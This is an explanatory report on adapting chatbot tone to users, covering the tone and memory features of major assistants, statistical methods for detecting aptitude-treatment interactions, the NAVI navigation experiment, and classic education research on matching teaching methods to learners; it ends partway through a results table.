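# Adapting a chatbot's tone to the user: who benefits, who is harmed, and what average results hide

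## What it means to adapt a chatbot's tone to its user

Tone personalisation means changing how a chatbot words its answers to suit the user. The facts and advice should stay the same, while the warmth, formality and often the length change. Some products let the user choose the tone. A system can also guess something about the user, such as personality, age or prior knowledge, and choose the tone itself. Either way, a tone that helps one person may harm another. Educational psychologists have already studied whether a teaching method could similarly help some students and harm others.

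Suppose someone texts a friend, sees that the friend has read the message, and hears nothing for an hour. They ask ChatGPT whether they are overthinking it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes sample answers to this question in each of its preset tones, which it calls "personalities". The Friendly answer begins "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", then says that an hour's silence may just mean the friend is busy and suggests putting the thought aside. The Efficient answer is three flat sentences, beginning "You are assuming intent from silence."

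A friendly answer might calm an anxious person, or they might enjoy it so much that they bring the same worry back the next evening. Someone who only wanted a quick check might find the friendly answer tiresome and a curt one adequate. Nobody can tell which answer is better for a user without knowing who is asking and measuring what happens afterwards.

### Aptitudes, treatments and the Big Five

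In this field, a *treatment* is whatever researchers vary between people, which in this report is usually the tone of a chatbot, a tutor or a message. An *aptitude* is any characteristic of a person, measured before the treatment, that may change how the treatment affects them. Aptitudes include personality, age and prior knowledge as well as ability. When the size or direction of a treatment's effect depends on an aptitude, researchers call this an *aptitude-treatment interaction*, or ATI.

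Recipes are an everyday example. Beginners cook a better dinner from a recipe that spells out every step, down to how soft the onions should be. Practised cooks keep losing their place in that version and do better with one short enough to fit on a card. Here the version of the recipe is the treatment and cooking experience is the aptitude. A magazine that tested both versions on a mixed group of cooks and compared the average dinner might well conclude that the wording makes no difference.

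The timing of the measurement matters because a long, friendly chat may change how sociable people say they are. If researchers ask afterward, the supposed aptitude may be partly a result of the treatment.

The usual measure of personality is the *Big Five*, which places a person on five scales: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). People can fall anywhere on each scale, so "an extravert" means someone towards the high end of extraversion. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the scientific gold standard and contrasts it with the better-known Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into rigid types and has been criticised for poor reliability and validity.

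The word "personality" can refer to the user's personality, which is an aptitude, or to the chatbot "personality" that a company offers in a settings menu, which is a treatment. A chatbot's personality need not resemble a human one. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues described their chatbot with eight separate dimensions, including "serviceability" and "subservience", because language models have no inner emotional states for a human scale to measure.

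### Warmth and formality

*Warmth* is the friendliness and care the wording conveys to the reader. *Formality* is how closely the wording follows the conventions of official or professional writing, such as avoiding contractions and slang. Either can change without the other, as four versions of one sentence show.

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | You're so close! Just add your signature on page 3 and you're done. | Thank you for the care you have taken with this form. It now needs only your signature on page 3. |
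| **Neutral** | No signature on page 3. Add one. | The form requires a signature on page 3. |

Presets tend to change several aspects of tone at once. OpenAI describes its Friendly preset as warm and chatty, and its Professional preset as polished and precise. OpenAI says the Professional preset also uses business jargon where the subject has some, and verb forms suited to a workplace in languages that mark formality in the verb. A researcher comparing the two presets would change warmth, formality and vocabulary together, and could not tell which one caused any difference.

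Content is even harder to hold constant. ChatGPT also has a separate warmth control, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates with two answers to a request for job interview tips. The neutral sample tells the user to research the company and confirm the logistics. The warm sample, which opens "You've got this", mentions neither, although OpenAI describes the less warm setting as keeping "the same response length and completeness". The two replies about the unanswered message also differ in substance, since the friendly one tells the user that they are probably overthinking, while the efficient one says it is too early to conclude anything. These are short illustrations for a help page, not measurements, but they show how easily a change of tone can change the advice.

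### Four ways a tone gets set

The simplest arrangement is *one tone for everybody*, chosen by the company. ChatGPT's Default preset, which OpenAI describes as "clear and neutral", is an example. The effects can still be unequal, because people can respond differently to the same wording. A company can also change the tone for all its users in a day. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) covered one such update, which brought more accuracy, more personalisation and fewer gratuitous emoji. Axios warned that even subtle changes of this kind can trigger a backlash.

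In *chosen personalisation* the user sets the tone. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave 60 people a chatbot with a five-point slider for each of its eight dimensions. Participants set the sliders before a conversation and could then move one at each turn. The tasks called for different kinds of support: talking through a stressful deadline, making sense of a nightmare, and working out how to lead a quarrelsome team. People wanted an engaging, helpful and decent chatbot for every task, but their other settings changed with the task. This complicates any scheme that gives each person a single tone, since the same person may want different tones for different tasks. Participants also reported greater trust, but they all had the sliders, so the study cannot separate the effect of being in control from the effect of spending time with a capable chatbot.

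Letting users choose the tone also has a weakness, because people choose what they like and may not know which tone helps them work, learn or notice mistakes.

In *inferred personalisation*, the system chooses the tone. It estimates a trait from evidence such as the user's messages or profile, then words its answer according to a rule that links the trait to a tone. The rule is often *matching*, which means using a tone that should fit the trait, frequently by resembling it, such as exuberant answers for an extravert and measured ones for an introvert. The system may misjudge the user, or it may judge correctly but apply a bad rule. For example, an introvert may work best with an exuberant assistant.

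In the fourth arrangement, a language model shifts its tone in response to cues in the conversation or stored memory, without anyone planning the adaptation. OpenAI (2025) allowed for this in the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Many of its default instructions are "guidelines", which context, background knowledge or a user's history can override without an explicit request. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the rule against swearing.

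Stored memory can carry such cues from one conversation to the next. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the hidden summary of his past chats that the system inserted at the start of each new one. A section headed "Assistant Response Preferences" included a remark that the user sometimes takes a "lighthearted or theatrical approach" but still expects practical content. This comes close to inferred personalisation because the system wrote a description of the user's manner and gave it to the model, though without a named trait or a stated rule for turning the description into a tone.

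Different ways of setting the tone can also conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional replies, may override or weaken the preset a user has picked. A user who selects Friendly today may get less friendly replies because of a remark they made months ago.

### What the main assistants document

As of late 2026, none of the product documentation discussed here describes a feature that guesses a user's personality and sets the tone from that guess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document tone settings or instructions, together with memory. Meta documents the use of personal traits but does not disclose whether they affect tone.

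ChatGPT has the most explicit controls. Besides Default, a user can choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical, and the choice applies to every chat, including old ones. For requests such as code or a résumé, ChatGPT follows the instructions and context instead. The user can also choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji in separate menus. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI announced these menus on 19 December 2025.

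ChatGPT's memory is less transparent. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains that a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", combines information from many conversations without being asked. A panel under a reply can show which sources contributed, but OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor. The memory page does not mention personality traits, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for mid-August to the end of October 2026 announce no tone feature based on them.

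Anthropic is removing the Concise, Explanatory and Formal tone presets from its assistant Claude, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Styles that users wrote themselves become "skills", which they can call up with a typed command. Users can also describe a tone in the general instructions that apply to all conversations. Meanwhile, Anthropic has expanded Claude's memory, which is on by default for individual accounts. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* includes "communication preferences and working style" among the things Claude remembers. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that since July 2026 Claude has updated these entries during conversations instead of relying on a daily summary. Users can read, edit and delete the entries. Memory excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

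A remembered communication preference is hard to classify as the user's choice or the chatbot's inference because it can be either. If a user tells Claude to be brief and Claude stores the request, the user has chosen. If Claude saves "prefers brief answers" after a run of terse messages, it has guessed, though it has guessed a preference and not a trait such as introversion. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude saves memories on its own as well as on request, so both cases are possible.

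The most direct way to control the tone of Google's assistant, Gemini, is to write instructions for it. In September, Google extended these instructions from Docs to Drive, Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail, so that Gemini follows a user's preferences on "style, tone, and formatting" without reminders (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). Google also runs a much more ambitious system, Personal Intelligence, which makes inferences from a user's email, photos, searches and viewing history if the user connects them. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) describes using it for recommendations, such as tyres that fit the user's car or restaurants near the hotel they have booked, but does not discuss tone. He concedes that Gemini can rely too heavily on an inference, for example by anchoring its answers to the fact that the user is a software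 engineer. This habit could plausibly affect Gemini's tone too, but Google has not documented whether it does.

Meta goes furthest in naming traits. In its help text for the Meta AI app, from around mid-2025, Meta states that a user's age and gender, and interests drawn from activity across its products, help "personalize your interactions with AI". Meta does not specify whether this changes what the chatbot suggests, such as which concerts, or how it speaks. The examples in SiliconANGLE (2025) concern content, such as Meta AI no longer suggesting Mac software once it works out that someone uses Windows. Meta has also offered a more natural, conversational voice, which it describes as an experimental demo. Users turn this voice on or off themselves, and Meta mentions no link to any trait.

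Users can partly check how a chatbot adapts to them. ChatGPT offers temporary chats without memory or custom instructions, and Google lets Gemini users regenerate a personalised answer with personalisation turned off. Comparing answers with and without personalisation may reveal that stored information changed the wording, but users can't learn from this whether the change helped them.

### Five outcomes that can disagree

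"Good" has several meanings in this research. *Satisfaction* is how much users like the answer or the assistant. *Trust* is their stated belief that the assistant is reliable and well-intentioned, whether or not it is. *Scrutiny* is how carefully they examine what it tells them, which researchers can observe when users check a claim, notice an error or tell a strong argument from a weak one. *Task performance* is the quality or speed of the work users produce. *Dependence* is how much they come to rely on the assistant and how hard they find it to manage without it.

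Researchers measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires, often minutes after a conversation. Scrutiny and performance can be observed in behaviour, though performance also depends on whether the assistant was right. Checking less saves time when an answer is correct but lets the mistake through when it is wrong, so the same drop in scrutiny can raise performance on one task and lower it on the next. Dependence may take weeks to appear, and it is not always a problem. Axios judged that OpenAI's update could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT by making it both more accurate and more personal. Relying more on an assistant is sensible if it has become more accurate but not if it has only become more personable, and a count of daily messages would look the same in both cases.

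A tenant might ask a chatbot whether she can still dispute a deduction from her deposit and get the wrong deadline. If the answer is warm, it pleases her and she trusts it, so she doesn't check her lease and misses the real deadline, whereas a curt answer would annoy her enough to make her check. Her neighbour asks the same question and gets the same wrong date, along with correct advice to photograph the flat before he leaves. He stops reading curt answers after the first line, but he reads the warm one far enough to find the advice, takes the photographs and uses them to get his money back. A satisfaction survey would record the warm tone as a success with both tenants.

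## How an average can hide opposite effects

Suppose the tenant who missed the real deadline lost £200 and her neighbour got £200 back. On average, the warm tone made no difference to the two of them. An *average effect* is the difference a treatment makes to the mean outcome of everyone in a study, so one person's gain can cancel another's loss. To see both, researchers have to estimate the tone's effect separately for different kinds of people.

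### The interaction formula

Preacher and Sterba (2019) describe how education researchers usually do this. They measure an aptitude before the treatment, measure the outcome afterwards in both the treated and untreated groups, and fit a linear regression. For a study of tone, a simple version is:

Y = b0 + b1T + b2A + b3TA + error

- Y is the outcome, such as a quiz score after a lesson with a chatbot.
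- T is the tone, where 0 means neutral and 1 means warm.
- A is the person's aptitude, such as prior knowledge on a scale from 0 to 10.
- b0 is the expected outcome for someone with an aptitude of 0 who gets the neutral tone.
- b1 is the number of points that warmth adds for that same person.
- b2 is the number of points that each extra unit of aptitude adds under the neutral tone.
- b3 is the interaction: the change in the effect of warmth with each extra unit of aptitude.
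- The error is everything else that makes people's scores differ, such as luck or a bad night's sleep.

For a person with aptitude A, the predicted effect of warmth is the prediction for T = 1 minus the prediction for T = 0. The terms b0 and b2A cancel, which leaves b1 + b3A. If b3 is zero, the predicted effect is the same for everybody. Otherwise it rises or falls steadily with aptitude and changes sign at A = -b1/b3.

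With the invented values b0 = 8, b1 = 1.5, b2 = 0.5 and b3 = -0.25, the effect of warmth is 1.5 - 0.25A. It is positive for prior knowledge scores (A) below 6 and negative for scores above 6.

| Prior knowledge (A) | Quiz score, neutral tone | Quiz score, warm tone | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 13 | 12 | -1 |

The knowledgeable students outscore the beginners under either tone. The coefficient b2 measures that gap, but only b3 bears on whether to vary the tone.

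In this example b1 is 1.5, which is the benefit of warmth for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it is easy to misread as the average effect. If the students' average score for prior knowledge is 6, the average effect is zero. A reader's comment under the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a real case, a 2010 study of hospital safety by Ginsburg and colleagues. The coefficient for leadership was roughly +1, and the interaction with hospital size was roughly -1. Leadership was therefore associated with more learning from safety incidents in small hospitals but not in large ones. According to the commenter, Ginsburg and colleagues took the +1 for a general effect and concluded that leadership matters everywhere, though more in small hospitals. Researchers can avoid this misreading by subtracting the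 average aptitude from everyone's score before they fit the model, so that A = 0 means a person of average aptitude.

### Ordinal and disordinal interactions

An interaction is *ordinal* when the size of the effect differs between groups but the same treatment is at least as good as any other for everyone studied. It is *disordinal* when the effect changes direction, so one treatment is best for some people and another is best for others. On a graph with aptitude along the bottom and one line for each tone, the lines cross only when the interaction is disordinal.

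If warmth helps beginners a lot and experts a little, a company can use a warm tone with everyone. Personalising the tone can improve the outcome only if warmth helps one group and harms the other.

Whether the lines cross depends partly on who took part. In the invented example above, a study of students with scores from 0 to 5 would find an ordinal interaction, since warmth adds 1.5 points for students who score 0 and still adds 0.25 for those who score 5. Researchers might reasonably recommend the warm tone for everyone. If they then recruited students with scores up to 10, the same formula would produce a disordinal interaction, and their recommendation would harm the most knowledgeable students.

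Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, compare two hypothetical psychotherapies, Y and Z. Therapists with two years of experience do equally well with both, and therapists with four years do better with Z. If the trend for each therapy is extended back to therapists with no experience, Y does better. A study of therapists with either no experience or two years would also have found an ordinal interaction, but with Y rather than Z as the safe choice for everyone.

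Extending a line like this is risky, because researchers who have measured only two levels of experience can't know whether the relationship is straight. The benefit of Z might level off after four years, or reverse. Smith and Sechrest advise starting with at least three points to model growth and change. They also object to splitting a continuous measure into groups such as "high" and "low", which loses information about the shape of the line. Even if the line is straight, -b1/b3 is only an estimate, and an imprecise one when b3 is small. A study might estimate the crossing point at 6 when the true one is beyond the end of the scale.

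Another weakness of ordinal interactions is that they can depend on the units. Suppose warmth doubles the number of practice questions students attempt, from 4 to 8 for beginners and from 20 to 40 for experts. The effect is five times as large for experts when measured in questions, but it is the same for both groups when measured in percentages, so the interaction disappears. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call such an interaction "removable" because some rescaling of the outcome that keeps the scores in the same order will make it disappear. An interaction whose lines cross can't be removed this way. If experts score lower with a warm tutor than with a neutral one, they will still score lower on any scale that preserves the order.

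Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust with ratings from 1 to 7. Nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, and people who already give a 6 have little room to go up. Smith and Sechrest argue that a statistically significant ordinal interaction is as dependable as a disordinal one. That is fair if the question is whether the result arose by chance, but an ordinal interaction in ratings may still reflect the rating scale more than the people using it.

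### A warm tone that looks harmless

The figures in this example are invented. A company compares a warm tone with its usual neutral one. For 70% of users warmth raises some outcome, say a score for the quality of their work, by 0.3 points. For the other 30% it lowers the score by 0.5 points. The average effect is

0.7 × 0.3 - 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21 - 0.15 = +0.06.

The company sees a tiny improvement and makes the warm tone standard. If it has a million users, 300,000 of them now do worse work, and each loses more than any of the other 700,000 gains. If the company could tell the groups apart and gave each its better tone, the average gain would be 0.21 points instead of 0.06.

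A larger study that measured only the average would have estimated the +0.06 more precisely and made the company more confident in a misleading figure. The company needs to have recorded, before the test, the characteristic that separates the two groups. Without that record, the only sign of the problem is that scores vary slightly more under the warm tone, which few people would notice and even fewer could explain. If the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 1 point under the neutral tone and both groups start from the same average, it rises to about 1.07 under the warm tone.

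### Why interactions are hard to detect

Even researchers who record the right characteristic usually need far more people to estimate an interaction than an average effect. Gelman calculated how many more in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). His derivation uses the *standard error*, which is roughly how far an estimate would typically fall from the truth if researchers repeated the study with new people.

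Take a balanced two-by-two study with N people. Half get the warm tone and half the neutral one, and each of those halves contains equal numbers of two kinds of people, a and b. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within a group. The average effect (the "main effect") is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people. The variances of the two means add up, so the standard error is

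√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is a difference between differences: the effect of warmth on people of kind a, minus its effect on people of kind b. It involves four means, each from only N/4 people, and its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

That is exactly twice as large. With 400 people and a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are 0.1 and 0.2.

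Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. If warmth adds 20 points on average, for example, it might add 25 for one kind of person and 15 for the other, an interaction of 10. Since the interaction's standard error is also twice as large as the main effect's, its estimate is four times less precise relative to its size. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

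Researchers often plan a study to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. In Gelman's simulation, the few studies that did find a significant interaction overestimated it by a factor of more than three on average, because an estimate close to the true size would not have reached significance.

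Several readers questioned the assumption behind the multiplier of 16, and Gelman agrees that it is only a starting point. The multiplier falls quickly as the difference between the two groups' effects grows.

| Effect in the two groups | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
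| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |

By the same arithmetic, effects of 60 and -20 would need only a quarter of the sample. The difficulty is therefore mostly in detecting mild interactions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives sample-size recommendations for 12 types of interaction, according to whether the effect in the second group is reversed, absent or weaker.

The 70/30 example is an extreme reversal. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a study needs about 8,700 users for 80% power to detect the average effect of 0.06, but only about 230 users to detect the 0.8-point difference in effect between the groups. So anyone who knew which users to compare could find the harm quite easily.

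That last condition is hard to meet. If the company sorts users with a questionnaire that misclassifies one in five people from each group, both of the resulting groups are mixtures. The apparent gap then shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.43, and the study needs roughly 730 users instead of 230. Errors in measuring the treatment have a similar effect, for instance when people assigned to a warm chatbot barely read its replies.

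Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow, two founders of research on aptitude-treatment interactions (ATI), suggested about 100 people per treatment, according to Smith and Sechrest. A study comparing two tones would then need about 200 people. By Gelman's formula, a balanced study of that size has 80% power to detect an interaction only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, such as a gain of 0.4 in one group and an equal loss in the other. Two hundred people are enough to find strong reversals but far too few to find mild differences. Smith and Sechrest found that almost no psychotherapy study met even this standard. One they considered fairly typical divided 116 patients among four treatment conditions.

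Many studies claim to find interactions, even though studies are often too small to detect them reliably. The research-methods blog Data Colada offers two main explanations. First, researchers may try one characteristic after another until something turns out significant. One of Gelman's examples is a claim that the effect of arm size on men's political attitudes depended on their parents' social class. Second, researchers may find a significant effect in one group but not in the other, and wrongly conclude that the groups differ. A non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, and the two estimates may be close together, one just over the significance threshold and the other just under it. To show that the groups differ, researchers have to test the difference itself, which is b3.

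### The NAVI navigation study

The small samples and the faulty comparison both matter in one of the few experiments that varied a chatbot's tone and measured how well people then performed. In *Mind the style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people in the United States to imagine arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents. They had to identify their embassy among 15 numbered buildings on a map of the city.

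Of these participants, 312 had up to eight minutes to get directions by chatting with NAVI, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A computer randomly assigned 155 of them to a friendly version and 157 to a direct one. The other 158 participants read written directions instead. Each group was about half women and half men.

Both versions of NAVI gave the same route, which went west to a church, north to the town hall, then east towards a castle near the embassy. Derner and colleagues told both to give the directions gradually and to hold back certain details, such as which church was the right one, until the user asked. They told the friendly version to be warm and polite and to offer local tips, and the direct version to be "direct, brief, curt, and to the point".

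The two sets of instructions also differed in more than tone. Derner and colleagues told the friendly NAVI to repeat the directions patiently from the beginning if the user seemed confused. They gave the direct NAVI no such instruction and told it not to suggest any follow-up or clarification. A confused user may have done better with the friendly version because it repeated the route, regardless of its tone.

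About 62% of people who used the direct NAVI found the embassy, compared with about 76% of those who used the friendly one. The difference is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 24), so some benefit is likely but its size is uncertain. People were also more satisfied with the friendly conversation, by 6 points on a scale from 19 to 133. They did not rate the friendly NAVI as significantly more helpful, although more people succeeded with it.

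Nobody used both versions, so we can't tell from these averages exactly how many people the friendly tone helped or harmed. It may have helped 14% of people succeed who would have failed with the direct version, and harmed no one. But the same two success rates are also possible if it helped 38% and caused 24% to fail who would have succeeded with the direct version. Looking at subgroups can narrow this range, and Derner and colleagues looked at women and men.

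The abstract of an earlier version, from February 2026, reported that the friendly style improved task completion among women only. The revised paper is more cautious. Among women, the odds of success were 2.86 times as high with the friendly NAVI as with the direct one (p = 0.0038). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that women were nearly three times as likely to succeed. Among men, the odds were about 1.35 times as high with the friendly NAVI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.388).

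The test of the interaction (p = 0.140) does not support concluding from these two results that tone matters to women and not to men. If women and men responded identically, a study of this size would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.8 for the women's odds ratio and 0.7 to 2.7 for the men's. The intervals overlap widely, and the men's includes both a modest harm and a benefit almost as large as the women's estimate.

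The study could detect an average effect but not a difference between the sexes because it estimated the difference less precisely. On the log-odds scale, the standard error was 0.249 for the effect of tone and 0.506 for the interaction between tone and gender. This is almost exactly double, as Gelman's formula predicts for a balanced study. Derner and colleagues had planned the sample mainly around differences between the tones, and intended the gender analysis as exploratory.

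A follow-up would need to be much bigger. If the true gap between women and men is as large as the one observed, the study would need about 1,100 chatbot users to have 80% power to detect it. If the gap is half the size of the average effect, as in Gelman's starting assumption, the study would need about 6,000.

Even a confirmed gap between men and women would not justify giving men the direct version. The estimate for men also favoured the friendly NAVI, though less strongly, so on these figures the friendly version would be the better choice for both (an ordinal interaction). Derner and colleagues reject automatic rules based on gender, partly because such rules risk reinforcing stereotypes.

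Another characteristic, how often people use chatbots, was more clearly linked to the results. Frequent users were more satisfied with NAVI but less likely to find the embassy. Derner and colleagues suggest that these users may rely too much on automated guidance and check it less against the map. This result belongs to b2 in the formula because it is a difference between people. It doesn't show whether frequent users would do better with one tone than the other. Participants also reported their chatbot use only after the task, when the experience might have influenced their answers.

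The people who did best overall had written directions and no chatbot. Derner and colleagues attribute this to the effort of holding a conversation in a task where the map was always visible and simple directions were enough. They caution against concluding that chatbots are bad at navigation in general. The written directions also had the advantage of including all the details that NAVI held back. For example, they told everyone that the right castle had four towers, while people chatting with either version of NAVI had to think to ask which castle it was.

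## What research on teaching found about matching method to learner

Since the 1950s, psychologists have looked for differences in how people respond to the same method, mostly in classrooms. The search grew out of Cronbach's (1957) presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, in which he complained that psychologists had split into two camps that took little notice of each other's journals.

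Experimenters gave people different treatments, compared the averages and treated the differences between individuals as error. In practice, they were looking for "the one best way" to teach everybody. Correlational psychologists measured those differences and used them to predict who would do well at a school or in a job. But they took the school or job as fixed, so in practice they selected the students who would cope with whatever teaching they got.

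Cronbach thought both habits led to bad decisions. A college can't use an entrance test to decide which students to put in a lecture course and which in a project course if the test predicts good grades in both. Cronbach expected general intelligence tests to have this weakness, because they predict success in nearly everything.

He admitted that his case rested on the assumption that such interactions exist. His one detailed example came from Vienna, where Wolfgang Böhm showed some children a sound film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo and had others read the text of the soundtrack. The two groups understood the story about equally well on average. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. If comprehension scores were about equally spread in both groups, the film was better for children with high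 test scores and the text for those with low ones, though nobody could explain why.

### Ten years of searching

Cronbach and Richard Snow then spent about ten years looking for more cases, according to *Lee J. Cronbach*, a memoir by Cronbach's former student Shavelson (2009). They hoped to find rules for assigning students to teaching methods, such as one method for students with high verbal and low spatial ability and another for those with the opposite profile. They published their handbook, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*, in 1977.

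While Cronbach and Snow's book was in press, Snow (1976) reported in *Research on Aptitudes* their conclusion that interactions clearly existed, but that few were well understood and none was ready for use in classrooms. Cronbach's verdict in 1989 was more negative. He wrote that "almost no ATI [aptitude-treatment interaction] effects were confirmed by multiple studies". Even matches that seemed obvious had failed. For example, a test of spatial ability did not reliably predict how much students learned from lessons full of diagrams. The two verdicts could both be right if many of the interactions were real but depended on the class, the teacher or the subject.

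The strongest interactions involved general ability. Students of above-average ability did well when the teacher left them to organise and interpret the material themselves, while those of below-average ability did well with highly structured lessons.

In some experiments, the better teaching method also depended on the student's personality. In a 1971 experiment that Snow describes, George Domino had one instructor teach four sections of introductory psychology, two in a structured style that rewarded conformity and two in a style that encouraged independence. Students who tended to achieve by conforming learned more in the structured sections, and independent students learned more in the others. Two other experiments, one in psychology and one in English, found that anxious college students learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, while calmer students learned more when they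 took part.

Penelope Peterson's 1976 study makes the finding about anxiety harder to apply. A teacher taught a two-week unit to four high-school classes, 94 students in all, and Peterson varied the amount of structure and student participation separately. Ability and anxiety together predicted which lesson suited a student, but neither did alone.

| | Low anxiety | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower ability** | Learned more with teacher structure | Learned more with little structure or participation |
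| **Higher ability** | Learned more with little structure or participation | Learned more with teacher structure |

Weaker, anxious students did better without structure here, so a school that gave it to all of them would have chosen the wrong lesson. Snow suggested that structure motivates weak students who aren't worried enough and reassures able students who worry too much. He was less sure why the weak, anxious students did so well without it.

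Andrew Porteus found much the same pattern in a year-long study of 56 students, but not on every test. It was strongest on the first economics test and absent from the first philosophy test. The teacher also began giving extra help to students who were struggling without structure, so the two methods became more alike over the year.

These results are suggestive at best. Peterson had only one class for each version of the lesson, so any peculiarity of a class would look like an effect of the teaching. When she measured seven more classes under their usual teachers, only some fitted her predictions. The link between structure and general ability has stronger support, because Cronbach and Snow saw it across a large literature.

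Peterson's students were also poor judges of what helped them. Able, anxious students liked the loosest lesson best, while able, calm students preferred lessons with a lot of structure and participation. Both groups learned least from the lessons they preferred.

### Cronbach's hall of mirrors

By 1975 Cronbach had lost much of his confidence. If the effect of structure depends on anxiety, it may also depend on ability, and their combined influence may differ between economics and philosophy, or between October and March. He compared the problem to a hall of mirrors, since each interaction may depend on another.

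With ten characteristics and one treatment, researchers can test ten simple interactions, 45 that involve a pair of characteristics and 120 that involve three. Testing the more complicated ones usually takes far more people, and society may change before anyone has collected enough data. Cronbach concluded that psychologists "cannot store up generalizations and constructs for ultimate assembly into a network". He thought they should settle for describing the facts of their own time. Shavelson, who admired him, hoped for more lasting knowledge.

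This worry is more pressing for chatbots because a company can change a chatbot's behavior overnight. By the time a careful study of how a warm tone affects anxious users is published, nobody may be using the model it tested.

### When guidance gets in the way

The *expertise reversal effect* has held up better than most findings about interactions between teaching method and learner. Guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or harmful for people who know more. For example, a recipe that spells out every step helps a new cook but can hinder an experienced one.

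The usual explanation concerns working memory, which can hold only a few items at once. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* separates the load that comes from the material itself from the load that poor design adds. A beginner who gets a fully worked solution to an equation can study the method without having to search for it. Someone who already knows the method has to read the same solution and fit it to what they remember, which uses attention they could have spent on a harder problem.

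"Expertise" here means knowledge of the particular task, so a student who has solved twenty equations of one type may count as an expert on them, while a professor of history may count as a novice.

Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) pooled 60 experiments on how the best amount of assistance depends on a learner's prior knowledge. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those with more knowledge did better with less, by about 0.4. These differences are large enough to be useful, but many of the experimenters were looking for this reversal and may have chosen materials likely to produce it.

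A much larger meta-analysis, *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021), collected 8,776 effect sizes and found that how much people knew at the start had almost no average relationship with how much they went on to gain, though the relationship varied widely between studies. Prior knowledge therefore doesn't make people better or worse learners in general, so researchers have to compare teaching methods to find out whom each one suits.

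### Polite and direct tutors

Most of these studies varied how much help students got, but *The Politeness Effect* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) varied how a computer tutor worded its help. Students spent about 36 minutes learning to use factory-simulation software while an animated figure gave them hints and feedback. A hidden human tutor chose the advice, and the program worded it politely or directly.

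The direct tutor might tell a student "Save the factory now". The polite one might ask "Do you want to save the factory now?" or propose doing it together. The wording came from Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, in which people want both approval from others and freedom to act. A blunt correction threatens both. This kind of politeness overlaps with warmth but has little to do with formality. When researchers tested tutor messages in German, switching between the formal and informal words for "you" did not significantly change how tactful people found them.

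This experiment isolated tone better than the NAVI experiment, where the friendly chatbot also had instructions to repeat the directions. Students with the polite tutor averaged 19.5 on the final test, against 15.6 with the direct tutor (p = 0.040). The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, but the analysis included only 37 students, and the 95% confidence interval runs from near zero to about 1.4.

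Fifty-one students took part, five of them in a pilot. Wang and colleagues left some out because of technical faults or extreme personality scores, and others because they could do the task without much help. Leaving out the most capable students seriously limits what the study can show about whether politeness helps some people and hinders others, because those students were the most likely to find it a nuisance.

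Among those who remained, politeness seemed to matter most for students who were new to the subject or had said beforehand that they preferred indirect help. Wang and colleagues published the averages for these groups, and the averages for everyone else can be calculated from the totals.

| Students | Polite tutor | Direct tutor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engineering background (28) | 18.8 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
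| Engineering background (9) | 21.4 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Preferred indirect help (13) | 20.4 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| Preferred direct help, or had no preference (24) | 18.9 | 17.1 | 1.8 |

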